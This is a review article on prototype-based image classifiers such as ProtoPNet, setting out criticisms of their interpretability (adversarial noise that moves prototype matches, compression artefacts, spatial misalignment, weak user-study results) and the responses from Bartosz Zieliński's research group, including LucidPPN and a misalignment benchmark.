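# Criticisms of prototype-based interpretability and Bartosz Zieliński's responses

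## How prototype networks explain a decision, and what critics question

An image classifier sorts pictures into fixed categories, such as bird species or car models. The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the pixels through many layers of learned arithmetic. People cannot find a readable reason for a particular answer by inspecting those layers, so interpretability researchers try to provide one. Some use post-hoc methods, which explain a network after it has been trained, often with a heat map of the pixels that seem to have mattered. These explanations only approximate what the network computed, and they can be wrong. Other researchers design networks in which the explanation is a step of the computation.

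Prototype-based networks are the most prominent design of this kind. They classify a picture by comparing pieces of it with pieces of training pictures, so the explanation is "this part looks like that part of a known sparrow". Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the standard example, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), in *This Looks Like That* (2018) and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. They compared its reasoning to that of an ornithologist who points to a bird's head and wing bars. Critics have since questioned whether the comparison holds. Bartosz Zieliński, a computer scientist at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, has co-authored several later prototype networks as well as studies that document their faults.

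### From pixels to a class score

ProtoPNet begins with a backbone, a convolutional network that starts from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs. The backbone turns a 224 by 224 pixel bird photograph into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell holds a feature vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version, and the space of these vectors is the latent space. The grid keeps the layout of the photograph, so the upper-right cell corresponds to the upper right of the picture, but only roughly, because pixels well outside a cell's own square also influence its vector.

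A prototypical part, or prototype, is another vector of the same length, which the network learns in training. Chen and colleagues gave each class ten. That makes 2,000 for CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species that has become the standard test for these models. The network compares every prototype with all 49 feature vectors. For each pair it subtracts one vector from the other, squares the differences and adds them up to get the squared distance d. It then converts d into a similarity score:

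score = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when the two vectors are identical. With ε = 0.0001, for example, a perfect match (d = 0) scores about 9.2. The score falls to about 4.6 at d = 0.01, 2.4 at d = 0.1, and 0.7 at d = 1. It approaches zero as d grows and never becomes negative, so a prototype that matches nothing in the picture contributes almost nothing.

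Not all later papers write the formula this way. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021), a critique of ProtoPNet, uses the plain distance where Chen and colleagues use its square. Two vectors 0.1 apart score 4.6 by the original formula and 2.4 by the other, so raw scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

The 49 scores for one prototype form a similarity map, which is enlarged to the size of the photograph to make the heat map that users see. The network uses only the largest of the 49 scores in its decision. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Keeping only the maximum discards information about how often a part occurs and where it sits relative to other parts.

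In the last step, the network calculates each class's score as a weighted sum of the similarity scores, using a separate weight for each prototype. Chen and colleagues start with a weight of 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. In a later stage of training, they push the negative weights towards zero to limit explanations of the form "it is this species since it does not look like that one".

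Suppose there are only two species, the amber reedling and the slate reedling (both invented), with two prototypes each, and a photograph gives these best matches:

| Prototype | Smallest d in the photograph | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Amber reedling, head | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Amber reedling, wing | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Slate reedling, head | 1 | 0.7 |
| Slate reedling, tail | 0.1 | 2.4 |

With weights of 1 for a species' own prototypes and 0 for the other's, the amber reedling scores 4.6 + 2.4 = 7.0 and the slate reedling 0.7 + 2.4 = 3.1. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one, giving the amber reedling about 98%. If the other species' prototypes kept their starting weight of −0.5, the scores would be 5.45 and −0.4, and the amber reedling would lead by a wider margin. The rows of the table are the explanation. They show the user each matched region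 beside its prototype, with the score it added. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, a red-bellied woodpecker's head scored 6.499 and its wing 4.392 against prototypes of that species.

### How a prototype gets its picture

People can't interpret a prototype's 128 numbers directly, so ProtoPNet needs a way to attach a picture to each prototype. Training first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. Besides rewarding correct answers, the training objective pulls at least one feature vector of each training image close to a prototype of the image's class and pushes feature vectors away from the prototypes of other classes. The next step, called projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from any training image of the same class. From then on, the prototype is identical to the vector of one cell in a real photograph. A final stage tunes only the weights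 of the sum.

Swapping the vectors could damage the classifier, but Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If projection moves the prototypes only a little, the correct class loses at most m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) points, and no wrong class gains more than that. Here m is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. A correct prediction stays correct if its lead is at least twice this amount. The product in the logarithm is always above 2, so with ten prototypes per class the guarantee covers only very confident predictions, with leads of more than about 13.9 points.

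To display a prototype, the program runs the prototype's source photograph through the network, enlarges the similarity map and finds the pixels at or above the 95th percentile. Users see the patch inside the smallest rectangle that encloses those pixels.

### Three premises behind the claim

Chen and colleagues claim more for these explanations than for a heat map that someone computes afterwards, since the network uses the similarity scores to classify. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, a survey that Zieliński co-wrote, trace the models' reputation for interpretability to a simple final layer, to decisions that depend on prototypes alone, and to prototypes that reflect meaningful parts of the data. For a user who wants to read the network's reasons off the screen, this comes to three premises:

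- The decision rests only on the prototypes.
- The patch on the screen conveys what the prototype means.
- The highlighted region of the new image is where the network found the match.

By construction, a prototype network's decision depends only on the prototypes, because only similarity scores enter the weighted sum. The main criticisms do not refute this, but they show that it guarantees little about interpretability, because the scores come from a backbone that is as opaque as any other deep network.

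Most of the dispute is about what the patch conveys. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that two patches can be close in latent space and share nothing that a person would recognise, and they produced such mismatches with noise too faint to see. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) got a prototype network whose prototypes were pieces of car photographs to classify birds with 85% accuracy. Ordinary prototypes can also fail to explain a decision when they show background or several features at once. A patch of branches may represent its prototype faithfully but give a user no information about the bird, and a patch with a beak, an eye and some sky doesn't show which of them mattered. Chen and colleagues noticed in 2018 that the training patches nearest to a background prototype usually came from a mixture of classes, and they used this to remove such prototypes automatically.

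The premise about location fails if pixels outside the highlighted region can change a prototype's score or move its best match. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura, Zieliński and colleagues call this fault spatial misalignment and measure it in several prototype networks.

A separate objection is that a network could satisfy all three premises and still be a poor choice if it makes more mistakes than an opaque one. On photographs cropped to the bird, Chen and colleagues reported that ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same backbone without prototypes, and more accurate with two of the six backbones. On uncropped photographs, their single networks reached only 72.7% to 75.7%. Poor tuning seems to explain part of the weakness. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) introduced ProtoPNeXt,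 a framework for building and tuning these models. With a systematic search over training settings and a similarity score based on the angle between vectors, the original ProtoPNet achieved the best accuracy of any prototype model on CUB at the time. One model from the framework reached 86.2% on uncropped photographs.

### Zieliński's research programme

Zieliński came to the subject from medical imaging, with a 2012 doctorate on detecting rheumatoid lesions in hand radiographs. A habilitation, the Polish qualification above the doctorate, followed in 2022 on interpretable machine learning for biomedicine. Jagiellonian University's staff page places Zieliński in the Department of Applied Computer Science and lists more than fifty publications, many of them with Dawid Rymarczyk, Jacek Tabor and Łukasz Struski, who co-wrote most of the prototype papers. Zieliński has also led a team at IDEAS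 NCBR, which hosts the Warsaw unit of the European research network ELLIS, and worked as a computer vision expert at the company Ardigen. ELLIS (2025) lists a newer grant for computer vision that uses less computing power.

From 2023 to 2026, Zieliński led a project, funded by Poland's National Science Center (NCN), that reads almost like a reply to the critics. According to NCN's *Interpretable and sustainable artificial intelligence with intuitive explanations*, it aimed to develop numerical measures of interpretability that need no human testers, draw on cognitive science for more precise visualisations, and bring models' measures of similarity closer to human perception. The last aim implies that existing models fall short here. The prototype work has continued under another grant that Zieliński heads, on drug discovery, which funded the model *ProtoQuant* (2026).

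In March 2023 Zieliński gave a talk on prototypical parts at GEIST's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Applications Seminar (AIRA)*, a weekly online series. The abstract calls ProtoPNet "self-explainable" and relates such models to the way people justify a judgement by matching what they see with remembered features. In the slides, titled *Interpretable Deep Learning with Prototypical Part*, Zieliński named two limitations of ProtoPNet. It needs a large number of prototypes because each belongs to a single class, and prototypes of different classes can look alike yet lie far apart in latent space, as with the fenders of two car models. ProtoPShare and ProtoPool, two successors from his group, address both limitations by letting classes share prototypes, and he concluded that the group's models are more interpretable. The fender example illustrates a problem Hoffmann and colleagues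 had described, in which a network's measure of similarity differs from a person's. Zieliński used the example as a reason to merge prototypes, but his slides do not cover the harder problem that the patches may mislead the user.

### The survey's findings

The survey with Elhadri goes much further. Two of its other authors, Jörg Schlötterer and Christin Seifert, helped create PIP-Net, a 2023 prototype network often used for comparison in this field, so the criticism comes from people who build these systems. The survey team asked why prototype models are still used less than opaque ones, and collected the open problems that researchers had themselves reported. The first version began with 1,032 papers that cite ProtoPNet and kept 45 from 17 leading venues. The 2026 revision kept 53 out of 1,395.

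Of the 45 papers in the first version of the catalogue, 37 proposed methods and only three were analyses. The catalogue also excluded workshop papers, including the critique by Hoffmann and colleagues. It therefore leans towards weaknesses that model builders mention when they introduce something better, which makes its severity more significant.

Elhadri and colleagues sort the problems into four groups. The largest concern is the prototypes. There are too many, some are redundant or show background, and the similarity score does not show whether colour, shape or texture produced the match. Using fewer prototypes makes a model easier to read but can reduce its accuracy.

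Under methodology, the authors group limited theory, delicate training, slow inference and the lack of an agreed way to judge an explanation. Tests with domain experts on real tasks would be the best evidence, but researchers rarely run them because they are expensive. Separate training runs of the same model also find different prototypes, a methodological problem that deserves more attention than it usually gets. Even if all three premises hold, two networks trained on the same birds could give different reasons for the same answer, and each explanation could be true of its own network.

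The criticisms about generalization concern the limits on what the models can do. Most of the work concerns fine-grained classification with one label per image, and the architecture cannot count how often a part occurs because it keeps only the maximum score. The remaining criticisms, about safety and use in practice, include biased training data, adversarial attacks and the risk that human corrections lower accuracy or, if made in bad faith, corrupt the model.

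For future work, the authors propose closing the accuracy gap, grounding new architectures in theory, letting experts add and remove prototypes, bringing the models' sense of similarity closer to people's, and agreeing on measures and benchmarks. They conclude overall that prototype models are not yet considered a valuable alternative to post-hoc explanation. When discussing theory, they go further and call the models "not intrinsically interpretable in practice" because training never requires a prototype to mean anything to a person, although other passages of the survey still describe the same models as intrinsically interpretable. The authors evidently think the design is worth repairing, and they would start with a stricter definition of a prototype that draws on research into human perception. They judge the working definition they found in the literature, a reasonably small and sufficiently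 large part of the input with some meaning to humans, to be "hardly actionable".

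## When the network and a person disagree about what looks similar

Hoffmann and colleagues at ETH Zurich argue that a prototype network's explanations depend on the network and people agreeing about what looks similar. ProtoPNet must rate two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person. An ornithologist's explanation depends on the same kind of agreement. When an ornithologist points at the heads of two birds and calls them alike, a listener can check because both see in much the same way.

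They derive this from a definition of interpretability, which requires an explanation to use a vocabulary the user understands and to match the model's actual reasoning. "This part looks like that part" is easy to understand, but it explains the network's reasoning to users only if the network judges the parts similar for the same reasons users would. Otherwise, users would have to interpret the opaque feature vectors.

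A network might score two patches as similar when they look nothing alike to a person, or score them as very different when a person can hardly tell them apart. Hoffmann and colleagues built an experiment for each case.

### Moving a head to the stomach

The experiment they call Head on Stomach starts with a bird photograph that ProtoPNet classifies correctly, and with a prototype that it finds in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. The experimenters then choose other cells of the grid, for example on the stomach, and look for noise that maximises this quantity:

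(average similarity score in the chosen cells) − (average similarity score in the original cells)

To find the noise, they compute how each pixel value affects the quantity, adjust the pixels slightly in the helpful direction, and repeat this 40 times. They keep each pixel value within 8 of its original value, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so a person can barely see the change. They add noise only to the regions that matter for the two sets of cells.

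In the published examples, the network still identifies the right species but now matches the head prototype to the stomach, often with a similarity score above 4, which is very high for these models. Hoffmann and colleagues attacked the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified test photographs and counted the attack as successful if at least one of the five moved. It succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with the deeper ResNet-34. Because only one of the five had to move, these figures overstate how easily any particular prototype moves.

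Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with such noise added, cut the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

### Compressed photographs

The other experiment involves no attacker. JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint artefacts. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, heavily compressed their photographs and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture of compressed and uncompressed images. A similar mixture could easily arise by accident when a dataset comes from several sources.

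They then showed the network compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photograph. The two look almost identical to a person, but without the compression artefacts, the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply and different prototypes scored highest. Accuracy also collapsed, as the middle columns of this table show. The last two columns give the results of a remedy in which every training photograph had a 50% chance of being compressed, whatever its species.

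| Backbone | Half the species compressed in training, test photographs compressed to match | Same network, test photographs uncompressed | Random compression in training, half the test species compressed | Same network, test photographs uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.19% | 44.75% | 74.70% | 76.32% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.14% | 46.12% | 76.58% | 77.70% |
| VGG-19 | 81.08% | 49.60% | 74.59% | 76.30% |

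The networks had evidently learned to use the artefacts as a clue, since an image with artefacts could not show a bird from half the species. If ResNet-18 stayed near 80% on the species it had always seen uncompressed, it must have recognised only about 9% of the birds from the other half. A user would have learned none of this from the explanations, which showed pairs of bird patches side by side.

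Random compression during training restored most of the accuracy and made the scores much steadier, although some of the erratic behaviour remained. Unlike adversarial training, it had little downside, but it works only for an artefact that developers already know about.

### Does it matter that noise can fool a network?

A defender of ProtoPNet could say that these experiments show nothing special about prototypes, because noise also fools ordinary neural networks. The results partly support this, since the accuracy of the normally trained networks fell to zero when Hoffmann and colleagues used noise of the same strength to change the predicted species instead of the explanation.

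They concede that both kinds of noise are known weaknesses and reply that applying them to an interpretability mechanism is new. That reply is rather weak, because a new demonstration of an old weakness might still be unimportant. Their own argument supports a better one. An opaque classifier gives no reasons for its predictions, whereas the case for ProtoPNet is that the match it displays is the reason. In Head on Stomach, the network gets the species right but gives an absurd reason, so checking the prediction would not reveal the problem.

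The compression result is harder to dismiss. Hoffmann and colleagues consider it the more relevant of the two for practitioners, whose images may differ in lighting, zoom or device. They worry most about medicine. Anyone can tell a stomach from a head, but a doctor hoping to learn something new from a network's prototypes may have no way to spot a bad match.

Baniecki and Biecek attacked the prototypes instead of the photographs. They took a ProtoViT bird classifier, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, and replaced each stored prototype with the closest vector they could find in a set of car photographs. They then fine-tuned the model for ten epochs. The best version's accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.7%, although the smallest version lost 6.7 percentage points. In one explanation, the strongest evidence that a bird was a least auklet was the resemblance between its eye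 and a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4.

Some of these matches look oddly reasonable, such as black wings paired with black car doors. Baniecki and Biecek see this as a warning about confirmation bias, because a person who expects a resemblance will usually find one. Their method requires full access to the model, and it doesn't work on networks such as PIP-Net that skip the projection step. They showed separately that someone who controls PIP-Net's training can plant a trigger that its explanations conceal. The car experiment is little evidence of how models behave when they haven't been manipulated, but it shows that high accuracy is not evidence that the prototypes are meaningful.

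### How often people see the resemblance

None of these experiments measures how often people and networks disagree about ordinary photographs. Hoffmann and colleagues accept that ProtoPNet's decisions are usually understandable, but they didn't test this with users.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared four kinds of visual explanation, including ProtoPNet's. They ran 19 studies with 950 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

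In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. In another task, they saw explanations for four candidate species and had to pick the right one. They were correct 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 71.2% with GradCAM, a post-hoc heat map, compared with 25% for guessing. The backbones and displays differed, so the comparison isn't fully controlled, but it doesn't support the idea that built-in explanations serve users better.

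Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to its matched region, and Kim and colleagues found no significant relation between these ratings and ProtoPNet's scores. The rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, and negative values seem to indicate agreement here. The reported p-values fit comparisons of only ten data points, too few to detect a moderate relation, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that the ratings and scores are unrelated. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation was only 0.06.

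Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticized HIVE for using fine-grained rating scales, which people interpret differently, and for testing two prototype networks on a single dataset. They also objected that it showed matches as rectangles, which often contain much more than the network's heat map does. Their study, also on Mechanical Turk, covered six prototype networks and one other method on images of birds, cars, and a small set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They outlined the strongest part of the heat map, required a qualification test and included check questions to catch careless answers.

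To measure resemblance, they showed two matches at a time, each consisting of a prototype and the region it had matched in a new photograph. Participants could choose either match, both or neither as showing the same thing. The researchers used the prototypes that mattered most to each decision, so irrelevant ones can't explain the results:

| Network | Matches that people judged similar |
|---|---|
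| TesNet | 42.98% |
| ProtoPNet | 40.41% |
| SPARROW | 36.74% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 35.03% |
| ProtoTree | 34.97% |
| ProtoPool | 31.71% |

Participants rejected most matches from every network. But they found 95.18% of TesNet's prototypes acceptable when they saw them without a match, so the prototype patches don't seem to be the only problem. Davoodi and colleagues suggest that a network can classify a photograph correctly as long as it is closer to the right species' prototypes than to the others', even if it is still far from all of them. In one test, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the animal photographs with just one prototype for each of seven classes, though its matches looked very little like the prototypes.

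ProtoPool came last, although Zieliński had presented it as an advance in interpretability. Participants could also predict its decision from its ten strongest prototypes only 48.77% of the time, compared with 96.01% for ProtoPNet. The set-up may partly explain these results. Davoodi and colleagues could train ProtoPool to only 49.53% accuracy on cars, well below their threshold of 70%. Participants in the prediction task also saw class numbers beside the prototypes, so the task partly measured whether they could tally numbers. This was easy with ProtoPNet but hard with ProtoPool, whose prototypes belong to several classes.

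One possible remedy is to show users several example patches for each prototype, as *This Looks Like Those* (2023) does with its model, *ProtoConcepts*. In the paper's user study, people given ProtoPNet's explanations answered 51.5% of questions correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing, while those given several patches per prototype answered 62.1% correctly. The extra patches help users work out what a prototype stands for, but they do not change how the network measures similarity.

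Nauta, van Keulen and Seifert (2023) noted that one prototype in earlier models could refer to several different real-world concepts. In *PIP-Net*, they tried to change how the network measures similarity. PIP-Net trains on pairs of altered copies of the same image and rewards the network for giving both copies the same prototypes. This brings the network's measure of similarity slightly closer to a person's judgment, at least for the alterations used in training.

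### LucidPPN separates colour from shape

Zieliński's most direct reply is LucidPPN, a network that Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2025) presented at the ICLR conference. Koryna Lewandowska works in cognitive neuroscience, and the paper starts from the observation that neural networks tend to rely on texture and colour, while people rely more on shape. A patch of a bird's head contains all three, so two heads may look alike to a user for one reason and be matched by the network for another.

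LucidPPN splits the evidence before the network can mix it. One branch, ShapeTexNet, receives a greyscale copy of the photograph and passes it through a deep convolutional network. The other, ColorNet, receives the colour photograph shrunk to the size of the feature grid and processes each pixel on its own. It cannot respond to shape or texture beyond a single pixel of that tiny image. For every prototype, each branch produces a grid of scores between 0 and 1, and LucidPPN multiplies them location by location:

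combined score = shape-and-texture score × colour score

The highest combined score in the grid becomes the prototype's score, and a species' final score is the average over its prototypes. In an example from the paper, a photograph of a lazuli bunting scored 0.90, 1.00, 0.81 and 0.72 on four body parts, for an average of 0.86. The 0.72 was the product of 0.8 for shape and texture and 0.9 for colour. If the colour score had been 0.1, the product would have dropped to 0.08, and the user could have seen that colour was the problem.

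Training also ties each prototype to a body part. A separate network, PDiscoNet, learns to divide birds into parts without part labels. LucidPPN uses its output as a guide, so that each position in the list of prototypes refers to the same part in every species. For each prototype, users see greyscale patches, a bar of typical colours and some colour patches.

To test how much the networks depend on colour, Pach and colleagues randomly shifted the hues in the CUB test photographs while keeping the brightness constant. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%, and LucidPPN's from 81.9% to 71.7%. ShapeTexNet alone stayed at 80.3%, because the shift leaves its greyscale input essentially unchanged.

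The test confirms that LucidPPN relies less on colour than PIP-Net does. It is less clear whether that brings it closer to human judgement, since colour helps people identify birds and a birdwatcher would also struggle with a blue cardinal. The more useful result is that LucidPPN's two scores let a user see when colour has counted against a match.

### What the user studies credit

In the preprint, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) reported a study with 60 crowd workers, half of whom saw LucidPPN's explanations and half PIP-Net's. In each of ten questions, workers saw the evidence for the model's two most probable species, without numerical scores, and guessed which one the model had chosen. They were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net.

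The difference is significant at the 5% level with the researchers' one-sided test (p = 0.044), but a two-sided test would give about 0.09. LucidPPN's explanations also always showed four parts, whereas PIP-Net's showed between one and four, so some workers had less evidence.

The ICLR version repeats these figures and those of the hue test, and adds results from 30 workers who saw a third model. This model had a single branch that received colour photographs, and it used the same guidance about body parts as LucidPPN. Its users scored 69.9%, slightly more than LucidPPN's users, but the difference was not significant. Pach and colleagues rightly conclude that most of the gain over PIP-Net comes from organising prototypes by body part. The study therefore doesn't support the colour split, which was meant to make the explanations less ambiguous.

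A further study, with 40 workers, tested the split more directly. Workers saw one part and rated how much colour had influenced LucidPPN's decision. Those who saw only the pictures got 49.50% right, no better than guessing, while those who also saw the numerical scores got 60.87%. The greyscale patches and colour bars did not seem to convey the role of colour by themselves, and users apparently learned it mainly from the scores.

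### The part of the objection that remains

LucidPPN removes one source of confusion about why two patches match, but its greyscale branch still mixes shape and texture. Pach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to separate the two, or to isolate contrast. This is a serious gap given their starting point, because a network that relies on texture and a person who looks at shape could still agree on a match for different reasons. *Personalized Interpretability*, by Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, including Zieliński (2025), instead involves users in aligning the prototypes.

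The greyscale branch is also an ordinary deep network, so there is no obvious reason for it to resist Head on Stomach. Noise in pixel brightness and many compression artefacts survive the conversion to greyscale. The colour branch might offer some protection, because LucidPPN multiplies the two branches' scores. To move a red head's match to a white stomach, noise would also have to overcome the stomach's low colour score, and very faint noise can hardly turn white into red. That protection would disappear on a bird whose head and stomach are the same colour.

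Pach and colleagues neither cite the critique by Hoffmann and colleagues nor rerun its two experiments. They do report a stability score, which other researchers devised to measure how well prototypes hold up when an image is disturbed. LucidPPN scores 66.3, better than ProtoPNet's 56.7 and ProtoPool's 58.4 but below the 72.1 of a model designed with that measure in mind. A model with a good average score could still fail under noise optimised to move a prototype. The closest counterpart to the Head on Stomach experiment in Zieliński's other work appears to be the spatial misalignment benchmark, which also modifies images adversarially, but only outside the highlighted region.

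## When the highlighted region is not what the network relied on

A user who sees a box around a bird's head will assume that the network matched the head. In ProtoPNet, the box comes from only 49 similarity scores, each standing for a 32-by-32-pixel square. Enlarging the map of scores to the size of the image fills the gaps between them with smooth intermediate values. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, warn that non-experts may mistake the result for an estimate of every pixel's contribution.

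A cell's receptive field, meaning all the pixels that can influence its feature vector, reaches beyond the cell's own square, so a finer grid would not be enough. Carmichael and colleagues found that in most of the backbones used by earlier prototype networks, the average receptive field is the entire image. The smallest average, in VGG-19, is about 70% of the image. Yet ProtoPNet draws its box around the strongest 5% of the map.

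*Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) shows with a small example that the enlarged map can even highlight the wrong corner. The example is a two-layer network that takes a picture of 3 by 3 pixels. Each layer shifts the picture one step down and to the right, and the second layer also skips every other position, which leaves a 2 by 2 grid. If only the top-left pixel is lit, only the bottom-right cell responds, so the enlarged map highlights the blank bottom-right corner. Wolf and colleagues chose these weights by hand. A trained network probably keeps a rough match between cells and places, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

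### Other ways to find the pixels that matter

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, replaced ProtoPNet's enlarged map with prototypical relevance propagation (PRP). PRP passes a prototype's similarity score back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among units in proportion to their contributions, until it reaches the pixels. They tried it on horse photographs, some of which had a watermark. ProtoPNet's map for one horse prototype highlighted a corner containing both grass and a watermark, and PRP showed that the network relied on the watermark text.

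Wolf and colleagues used Shapley values, an idea from game theory, to credit each pixel with its average effect on the distance to the prototype over all possible sets of the other pixels. Computing this exactly would take too long, so their method, ProtoPFaith, approximates it. To compare it with ProtoPNet's maps, they removed pixels from each prototype's source photograph in the order of importance each method assigned and measured how far the features moved away from the prototype. On CUB, the score was −3.72 for ProtoPFaith's order and −0.0004 for ProtoPNet's, where a lower score means the removed pixels mattered more.

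The new maps suggest that prototypes draw on most of the photograph, often including much of the background. Wolf and colleagues admit that this makes them harder to read, but if a prototype really depends on most of the picture, an accurate map can't highlight only the head.

Carmichael and colleagues address the cause with PixPNet. They cut the backbone off at an earlier layer, so that each cell depends on less of the image, and show the user the exact receptive field. With an average receptive field of 9.7% of the image, PixPNet reached 75.3% accuracy on uncropped CUB photographs. Accuracy rose to 79.8% with a receptive field of 52.5%, and to 81.8% in the best version, where each cell's receptive field covered the whole image. More precise localisation therefore reduces accuracy, although the middle setting loses only two points.

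They also tested the maps by starting from random noise and restoring a photograph's pixels in the order of importance each map gave them. With a ResNet-18 backbone, recovering a prototype's original score took 4.1% of the pixels using PixPNet's map, 25.4% using PRP's and 96.8% using the enlarged map. With ResNet-50, PRP did no better than the enlarged map.

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, kept the enlarged map and changed the training. Their method makes the pattern of similarities among the final grid's cells resemble the pattern in an early layer, where each cell still depends on only a small area of the image. They also devised the stability score that LucidPPN's developers later used, and a consistency score. A prototype counts as consistent if a box around its best match contains the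 same body part in at least 80% of a species' test photographs. With ResNet-34, 15.1% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, compared with 32.4% for ProtoPool, 53.3% for TesNet and 70.6% for their own model.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a more recent alternative, does not use an enlarged map. Its network has special layers that allow each concept's activation to be written as an exact sum of contributions from the input pixels.

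### Measuring spatial misalignment

Sacha and colleagues define spatial misalignment as the largest change in a prototype's similarity map that alterations outside the highlighted region could cause. If only the highlighted region mattered, the misalignment would be zero. They can't test every alteration, so they search for one that causes a large change.

For each CUB test photograph, they take the prototype with the highest score, enlarge its map and draw the smallest rectangle around the top 10% of values. This box is larger than ProtoPNet's own. They then use the network's gradients to find changes that lower the prototype's score, and apply them only outside the box. The search takes 40 steps of at most 0.01 each, so the total change is at most 0.4.

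Three measures compare the explanation before and after:

PLC = 1 − average of (area inside both boxes / area inside either box)

PAC = average of (g − g′) / g

PRC = average of (r′ − r)

PLC stands for prototypical part location change. PAC is the activation change, where g and g′ are the prototype's highest scores before and after the attack. PRC is the rank change, where r and r′ are the numbers of prototypes from other species that outscore the prototype before and after the attack.

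Suppose an attack moves a 100-by-100-pixel box 50 pixels to the right. The two boxes share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so PLC is 1 − 1/3, or 67%. If the prototype's score falls from 4 to 3, PAC is 25%. If no foreign prototype outscored it before the attack and six do afterwards, PRC is 6.

With a ResNet-34 backbone, ProtoPNet had a PLC of 24.0%. Shifting every box sideways by 14% of its width would give about the same figure, but so could a few boxes moving across the image. PAC was 23.7% and PRC was 13.5. With VGG-16, which has a narrower receptive field, PAC was only 7.0% and PRC was 1.2, which supports the idea that wide receptive fields cause the problem.

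### Training a network to ignore the surroundings

Sacha and colleagues propose a two-part solution. The first part is an additional training loss. The network processes each training image twice, first whole and then with everything masked except the region highlighted by a randomly chosen prototype of the correct class. The loss is the distance between the two similarity maps, so it penalises any influence from outside the region. The second pass lengthens training by about 40% on average.

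The second part, masking augmentation, adds almost no time. In half the training images, it covers one to six random rectangles with grey or noise, each 10% to 50% of the image's width and height.

The table shows results on CUB, averaged over three training runs. The treated versions are the ones Sacha and colleagues judged best. For TesNet, that was masking without the loss.

| Network | PLC (%) | PAC (%) | PRC | Accuracy before attack (%) | Accuracy after attack (%) |
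|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, treated | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| TesNet, treated | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoTree, treated | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9 | 78.0 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoPool, treated | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |

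ProtoPNet improved greatly without losing ordinary accuracy. ProtoPool, which Zieliński's group designed, barely improved, and its small drop in PLC is within the variation between training runs. Sacha and colleagues suggest that this may be due to focal similarity, ProtoPool's scoring rule, which is meant to produce more salient explanations. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with ProtoPool's PLC, which was the worst of the four models even before treatment.

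The two parts of the fix have different effects. On birds, masking alone reduced ProtoPNet's PLC to 16.7% and kept accuracy after the attack at 77.0%, higher than when masking and the loss were combined. The loss alone reduced PAC to 2.9%, but accuracy after the attack was 66.5%, slightly below that of the original network. So on birds, the loss mainly makes the explanation more stable, while masking mainly protects the prediction. On cars, masking alone did not help, but the combination reduced PLC from 35.3% to 12.5%.

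TesNet was fairly robust from the start. Sacha and colleagues trained it without its special loss terms, found little difference, and concluded that its similarity function was probably responsible. If so, PAC partly measures the scoring formula. ProtoPNet's logarithmic score falls steeply near a perfect match, so a small shift in latent space can produce a large PAC. PLC is safer for comparing networks that score matches differently.

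### What a worst-case test says about ordinary photographs

The attack is strong. If the budget of 0.4 applies to pixel values between 0 and 1, it allows changes of up to 102 on the 0 to 255 scale, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues allowed 8 when they moved a head prototype to the stomach. If it applies after the standardisation that ImageNet backbones normally require, the limit is about 23. Ordinary photographs do not contain noise optimised against one prototype, so a PAC of 23.7% does not estimate how much scores change when a bird moves from a branch to a lawn.

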